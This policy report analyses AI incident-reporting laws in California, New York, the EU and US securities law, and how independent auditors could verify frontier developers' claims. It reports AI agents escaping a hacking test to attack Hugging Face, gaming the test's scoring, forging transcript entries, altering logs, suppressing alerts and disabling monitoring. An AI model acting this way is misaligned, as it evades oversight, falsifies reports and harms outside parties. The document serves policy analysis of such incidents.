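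### Why the attack on Hugging Face didn't count

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and spent more than two days attacking another company. This looks like exactly the kind of event that an AI safety law should cover. But the state said that it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

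- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour don't count.

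The clause on weights is the easiest to rule out. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, which stores many models, the incident would have counted under that clause only if someone had died or been injured as a result.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the attack, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count towards the total, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't. No published account of the attack suggests losses on that scale.

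OpenAI lost control of its agents, as it later acknowledged to the state. The clause on loss of control would have covered the incident if anyone had been hurt, but purely digital attacks rarely injure anyone directly.

The clause on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm, and the state's conclusion is more open to argument here. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a hacking test isn't obviously one of those. OpenAI could argue that breaking out through a technical flaw isn't deception, and that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased", so each side could argue for its own reading.

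OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That incident fits this clause better because it happened outside a test, and because suppressing an alert sounds much more like deception than escaping from a sandbox does. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the confidentiality rule means the public wouldn't know.

The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it has the same weakness as the definition of that term. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to hurt someone but hasn't yet done so, the loss of control doesn't count as a critical safety incident and the rule doesn't apply. The rule can apply before any harm has happened only if the incident involves deception of the developer.

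SB 53's other duties wouldn't have filled the gap. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but one of the two models in the attack had not been released. The summaries of risk from internal use might have covered weak isolation, but only if OpenAI had assessed that risk and thought it worth including.

Officials wouldn't have learned of this attack any sooner under a wider definition. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and announced the incident the next day, before the deadlines that would have applied, which were 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. A wider definition would have made more difference to the 80 or more other losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California months later. If the law had covered those, the state might have received a dated description of each as it was reported, instead of a disputed total.

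### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 21 August, a month after announcing the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models couldn't bypass a company's internal controls.

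The monitoring duty is the most useful part of this, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. The request came just after OpenAI had been caught monitoring badly, and the rule would also bind its competitors. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that these didn't trigger California's law either.

OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit this definition, as would the access to Australian government data. A model that disabled its own developer's monitoring wouldn't, because no third party is involved. A model that crashed another company's servers without reading anything probably wouldn't either.

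CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's tougher bill, in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down.

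The agencies' November report recommends wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. These are proposals for the legislature, which returns on 7 December, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that they have no legal force. SB 53 does not currently allow the state to order a developer to shut down a model.

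### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied most of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same problems there. The state made its law less strict in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and defined large developers by revenue, as California does. The final version has no third-party audits or whistleblower protection, though earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

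The shorter deadline is the best-known difference from California's law, but when the countdown begins may matter as much. California's 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay its report until an investigation confirms the incident.

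New York will also have a dedicated office, inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with the office and renewing it every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't cover the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

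The office's power to make rules is more promising. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It probably couldn't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the statute sets it, but it might be able to require a separate report on less serious escapes without new legislation.

California and New York can each accept compliance with federal reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. No such federal system exists yet, but the Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system might qualify. New York would still get a copy of every incident report, but California's law doesn't require one, so California officials could end up knowing less than they do now.

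Illinois has a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's computing threshold is a tenth of the American states'. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, so the Commission can learn of a powerful model during training, before there is anything to put in a system card. Developers must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

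The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time they release it in Europe. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, by contrast, most of the risk information goes to the public, and the state receives a few summaries.

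The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code is more specific about deadlines, giving signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must then keep the AI Office informed and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

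The Code comes much closer than SB 53 to covering the Hugging Face attack, because a cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. However, the Act excludes models that companies use only for research and development before release. One of OpenAI's two models was unreleased, so the duty would have depended largely on the other. The exclusion could matter a great deal in future, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

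The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model or its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for the developer to report one. The fines are also much larger than American ones. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate reported in August, would be almost $2 billion.

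### The gap in federal law

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour in an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company may have no clear obligation to make public something alarming it discovers in testing. It can keep the result to itself if nobody has lost data or money and the company isn't in an industry with its own reporting rules.

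Some older laws apply once harm has occurred. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. These duties generally fall on the organisation that held the data. After an attack like the one in July, Hugging Face might have had to notify its users, but OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, might not have had to notify anyone.

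Consumer protection law punishes misleading statements but doesn't require a company to make any. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that claimed its safeguards worked while hiding known weaknesses. That gives companies a good reason to be careful about what they promise, but the agency would have less basis to act against a developer that published no claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could also prosecute a company under fraud and computer crime laws if it could show that the company had recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. Such a prosecution would come long after a warning would have been useful to officials.

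A developer that finds in testing that its model can build a weapon, and then decides not to release it, may not have to report anything to the federal government. In California, a large enough developer that uses the model internally might report the finding to the state in a summary of risks from internal use. The European Commission might know from the computing notification that the model exists, but not necessarily what it can do.

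### What a stock-market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about the main risks to its business, both before it lists and every year afterwards. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Courts treat information as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, they weigh how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

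In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose building on this system by having listed companies report material AI incidents in the same way as cyber incidents and explain each year how they manage AI risks. They think the cyber rule has worked because companies now disclose incidents faster and in a form that is easier to compare. They also see an advantage in judging an event by its effect on the business instead of by abstract measures of capability, because courts and investors already know how to assess business effects.

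A collection of 7,856 AI-related filings suggests that listed companies don't volunteer much about AI risk under the present rules. Companies made these filings to announce significant events between November 2022 and September 2025, and almost all concerned business deals and financial results. More than half of the Fortune 500 mentioned AI as a risk in annual reports in 2024, but often in standard phrases that gave investors very little information.

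A deeper problem with relying on materiality is that a danger to the public may matter little to shareholders. Suppose a company with $65 billion in annual revenue finds a 1% chance that its model will cause $1 billion of damage, and expects to pay for all of it. The expected cost is $10 million, or about 0.015% of a year's revenue. A regulator should care about that risk even though investors might reasonably not. Damage to the company's reputation could still make the finding material, but the duty to disclose would then depend on how badly customers would react rather than on how many people are in danger.

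The cyber rule also fits AI incidents poorly. It is meant for companies whose own systems or data are at risk, but in July OpenAI's agents were attacking someone else's systems. A listed developer in that position would have to decide whether the resulting lawsuits and lost business were material to its investors. If that decision took three weeks, the four-day reporting period would start only afterward.

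Google, Microsoft and Meta already have to report regularly to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, so the law against defrauding investors applied to them but regular reporting requirements didn't. They could stay private partly because Congress loosened the rules in 2012. Before then, a large company with 500 shareholders of record had to start reporting publicly. The limit is now 2,000, or 500 who aren't wealthy or professional investors, and employees who received shares as pay don't count. Listing its shares would make a private developer disclose more, but most of the new information would be about money, and the SEC couldn't use it to make a model safer.

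### How close do these laws come to a trigger?

SB 53's opening findings state that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. But the act only requires the Office of Emergency Services to read the reports, and any further action is optional. New York's findings use almost the same sentence but mention only monitoring, which describes both laws more accurately. Neither law counts a dangerous capability as an incident, so OpenAI's discovery that Astra could break into hardened systems would have gone into the report that accompanied the model's release, and officials would not have had to do anything.

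The EU comes closest to having a real trigger for government action. Developers automatically take on new duties when a model crosses a computing threshold, but that threshold is based on the model's size rather than on evidence of danger. An incident report or an alarming model report can lead to an evaluation and then to restrictions. These powers are strong, but the Commission decides whether to take each step, so how well they work will depend on its staff and political will.

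Under the American laws, a disclosure can also trigger duties for the company rather than the government. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks and can be fined if they don't. In its framework, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. If OpenAI relies on that framework for SB 53, designating Astra as Critical turned a voluntary promise into a duty that California could enforce. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can also keep a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic does, and promise less there than in its better-known policy.

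A dispute over an earlier OpenAI model shows how hard such a duty may be to enforce. In 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. A court would have to decide what the company meant by its wording. California's November lawsuit won't settle the question, because the state didn't bring it under SB 53.

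## Can independent verification make the disclosures trustworthy?

California receives incident reports and risk summaries from frontier developers but has no routine way to check them, and New York will soon be in much the same position. Outside evaluators have done most of the checking so far, using access that the developers chose to give them. How far their findings can be trusted depends on what they are allowed to see and whether they are free to displease the company.

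### What a verifier can check at each level of access

Someone who has only the published documents can check a developer's argument but not its facts. They can notice that a promise has disappeared or that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Zhu's comparison of old and new safety frameworks and the review of biological tests by Reed and colleagues were both checks of this kind. Confirming a claim about a capability, a safeguard or an incident requires evidence from another source, such as the software maintainers to whom OpenAI reported Astra's zero-day flaws.

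A verifier who can also use the model can confirm that it has a particular capability. This works best with a version that has no safeguards, because the ordinary version may refuse the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought.

Testers can also refute a claim about a model's or product's safeguards by using it. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the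 computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it might have reported that the safeguards held. A failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works, just as a failed task is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly when the model may recognise the test. A verifier also learns almost nothing about past incidents from using the model.

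Deeper access covers the model's internal activity, its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. A verifier with this access can look for test answers in the training data, or for signs that training rewarded the model for hiding something. These checks give better evidence that a low score is genuine, and they also help in assessing safeguards. METR writes that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has simply learned to evade its monitors. Methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still at an early stage, so they can support a developer's claim but can't prove it.

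Checking claims about incidents, or about whether safeguards work in daily use, requires logs and conversations with staff. The logs also need checking. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports such false entries in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had. The entries they found came from agents testing the method, and were easy to notice. Agents also altered some action logs, though not the records that the transcripts came from. A verifier therefore needs to know how a company produces its logs and whether a model could have changed them.

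The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and applying independent methods. Confirmation takes less work, because the verifier only reviews how the company ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. But a verifier who only does this may miss a danger the company never tested for.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could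 an auditor rule out being deceived by the company about something important. For now, an audit can make such deception harder and riskier but can't rule it out.

### What happened in Gujarat when auditors no longer depended on their clients

An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it, since the company may not rehire it after a harsh report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat.

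Since 1996 a court had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The going price often didn't cover the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

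The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check.
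- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

To learn what was happening under the old system, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of the other plants. In 29% of audits there, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention.

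The new system made auditors 23 percentage points less likely to file a false report of compliance, a reduction of about 80%. The readings they reported were also higher, by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from hiring more honest auditors.

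A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but that evidence didn't come from the random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Repeating a pollution reading is easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model could replace an expert in biological weapons.

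Back-checks would also have to be more frequent in AI, because there are so few developers. Each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated by the agency, so an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. At the same rate, an AI auditor who wrote one misleading report a year would have only a 20% chance of being checked. Officials might need to repeat part of every audit to have the same effect.

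### Why paying only for violations can fail

Paying verifiers for each violation they catch is another way to make them tougher. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that good detection costs a regulator $2 million per company, and the government pays the regulator $10 million for every unsafe company it catches. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator catches nobody and loses $2 million per company. A poor regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore don't invest in detection, and companies continue to behave unsafely. The bounty fails because it doesn't reward deterrence,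 which is the best thing a regulator can achieve.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. If the payment is $3 million, a good regulator in the example keeps $1 million. A poor regulator keeps $3 million unless the government discovers its failure, so investing in detection is more profitable only if the government discovers more than two-thirds of such failures.

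This condition is demanding, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a government able to monitor the market itself. Their model also assumes that companies can tell good regulators from poor ones, and that poor ones detect nothing. If the risk from AI is low, the scheme slows companies unnecessarily. The model supports the back-checks in Gujarat, where auditors lost money for being wrong, not for finding a plant clean.

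### METR's assessments

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It relies on donations, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

METR's broadest assessment so far was a pilot covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2025) had announced that it would periodically assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI, without waiting for a particular model's release. The four companies gave METR technical access to their models and confidential information about capabilities, alignment and control measures, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy. Each company received a private report, and METR published a joint *Frontier Risk Report* of more than 300 pages.

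METR (2026) wrote afterwards that this access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed, though this is METR's judgement of its own work. The report documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder, and no single system card could have provided that information. A regular assessment of whole companies can also cover models in internal use. But participation was voluntary, and xAI wasn't among the four companies that took part.

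METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how a developer can keep control over what an evaluator publishes, even without paying it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. By METR's account, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

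The investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined a single event in more depth. According to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, with the raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

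OpenAI's data made it possible to reconstruct in detail what the agents had done. Within about four hours of starting to use a shared message board, the agents had a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Agents most often joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Only OpenAI had the data for these findings, and an outsider could not have reached them from its public statements.

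But the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's planned repairs. It also left out agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

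OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the independent one. Greenblatt's team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. An official reading both reports could be fairly confident about what the agents did that week, but would have only OpenAI's word on why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs would work. Those questions matter most to a regulator deciding whether to let such tests continue.

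METR had already asked for more than this in July, about a week after OpenAI announced the attack. It urged companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigations or at least review the results.

### Testing by the British and American governments

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI are state-backed and don't need a developer's money. They have also found serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI gave CAISI's testers early access to ChatGPT Agent so that they could learn how the system worked, and the testers later attacked the released version.

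These arrangements are voluntary, so the company decides whether testers get access and how much they see. They also seem designed mainly to help developers fix flaws. A developer has good reason to cooperate with testers who report a vulnerability to it privately. If the same finding could lead to an order against the developer, government inspections would have more force, but the developer might be less open with testers, and the present testing depends on that openness.

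Outside testing can also cause accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet and acted beyond the tests' intended boundaries during cyber evaluations by outside testers, including the British institute. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which testers often need to measure what a model can do. Inspectors who run dangerous models therefore need secure test environments, as developers do.

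### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this with "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried independent verification on a small scale. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI accompanied them and kept its devices in the building. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

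The pilot tested a safeguard far more thoroughly than a reader of system cards could. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so readers are again relying on the company's word that the monitoring is now sound.

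On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A broader test of the monitors depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
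- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

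This access covers material that outsiders seldom see, including unreleased models and training records, but it falls well short of what an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

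The restrictions on conversation matter because employees often know which records an assessor should ask for. Employees may also hesitate to raise a concern if the company will be told. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

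Apollo's publishing terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so officials would at least know what to ask about first.

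The four assessments mostly concern safeguards and the behaviour of models in training. According to Mowshowitz, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California therefore remain largely unexamined outside the company and the state.

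### The White House Accord and state audit laws

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented these agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

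Each company promised four layers of checks, which Kumari describes in *US AI accord* as controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

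Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports the January date as the deadline for the independent committee overseeing the checks to meet. Both accounts may be right, in which case companies could choose their auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

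The accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, because the company picks and presumably pays the auditor. It is weaker in one respect, since Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues think plants under the new system cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures. An AI developer whose audit goes only to its own board has less to fear from a bad result, though directors may worry that ignoring one could lead to lawsuits.

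States could legislate on auditing. Ziosi and others note in their Carnegie report that Illinois, whose bill was SB 315, is one of the states that followed California's SB 53. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. A developer that can choose among several approved bodies may prefer the most lenient, so the certifiers would need oversight. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help officials trace a bad auditor, but wouldn't by itself change who pays for the audit.

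The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experimental system | Random assignment | A central pool | The plant and its emissions | The regulator and the plant |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR and each company, by agreement | METR's donors; companies supply use of their models | Models and confidential information | Each company gets a private report; the public gets a joint one |
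| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | METR took no payment; OpenAI bore the cost of the AI models used in the analysis | About 1,300 transcripts and some staff | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| British and American institutes | Company and institute, by voluntary agreement | Presumably the governments | Models and products, sometimes before release | The company; the public if either side publishes |
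| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | METR's policy is to take no payment; terms for the others may differ | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI; the public gets reports with limits on their content |
| White House Accord auditors | Each company | Presumably the company | Whatever the company and auditor agree | A committee of the company's board |

### Few experts, many secrets and short-lived results

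The same few organisations appear repeatedly in these arrangements. METR alone assessed four companies, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested OpenAI's monitors and then joined the embedded programme. Its teams are small, and three people had only six days to study an incident involving about 1,200 agents. If every signatory of the accord wants a capable auditor by the end of December, some will probably have to accept one with little experience of frontier models.

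Training more auditors takes time, and developers can offer the best of them other work. Mowshowitz writes that The Information reported OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire reportedly declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusual conflict of interest, even if it isn't paid for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry.

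Companies have legitimate reasons for limiting access. A person who has worked inside one developer could take valuable methods to a rival, and details of a weakness in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. Showing sensitive material only on the premises or to part of the audit team reduces these risks. Auditors could also publish a shortened report and give the full one to a regulator. The 61-page report on OpenAI's monitors could have gone to officials without revealing anything to attackers, provided the officials could keep it secure.

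Tests also change quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works for days with software tools. Even an honest, independent audit firm may wrongly certify a model if it uses last year's methods.

Brundage and colleagues note that a change to a model or the software around it can make even a sound audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Developers sometimes release new models only weeks apart, so an assessment that takes as long as Apollo's could easily finish after the developer has replaced the model being tested. Yearly audits would suit security practices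 and management better than they suit individual models, which need a new check after a major release or serious incident.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 reform. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, the 2002 reform let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, and Congress didn't adopt compulsory rotation even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it.

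Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR takes no fees, but it needs a developer's permission each time it studies unreleased models or internal logs. A developer can penalise a critical evaluator by agreeing to a narrower scope next time or inviting someone else. An evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't face that pressure. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act already come close to such a right.

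## How could a disclosure trigger be written into law?

A legal right of access would let officials check a developer's claims, but a law also has to set out how they may act on their findings. By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier AI. Legislators, companies and campaigners had proposed several, which differ most on who may stop a model and how much proof they need.

### The choices a law has to make

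Any law that ties oversight to a disclosure has to settle eight things:

- the event that starts the process, such as an incident, a dangerous capability or an admission that the developer can't rule one out
- who declares that the event has happened
- who checks the declaration
- what follows, and whether officials must act or may choose to
- the deadline, and when it starts to run
- how the company can appeal, and whether the measure applies in the meantime
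- how the measure ends
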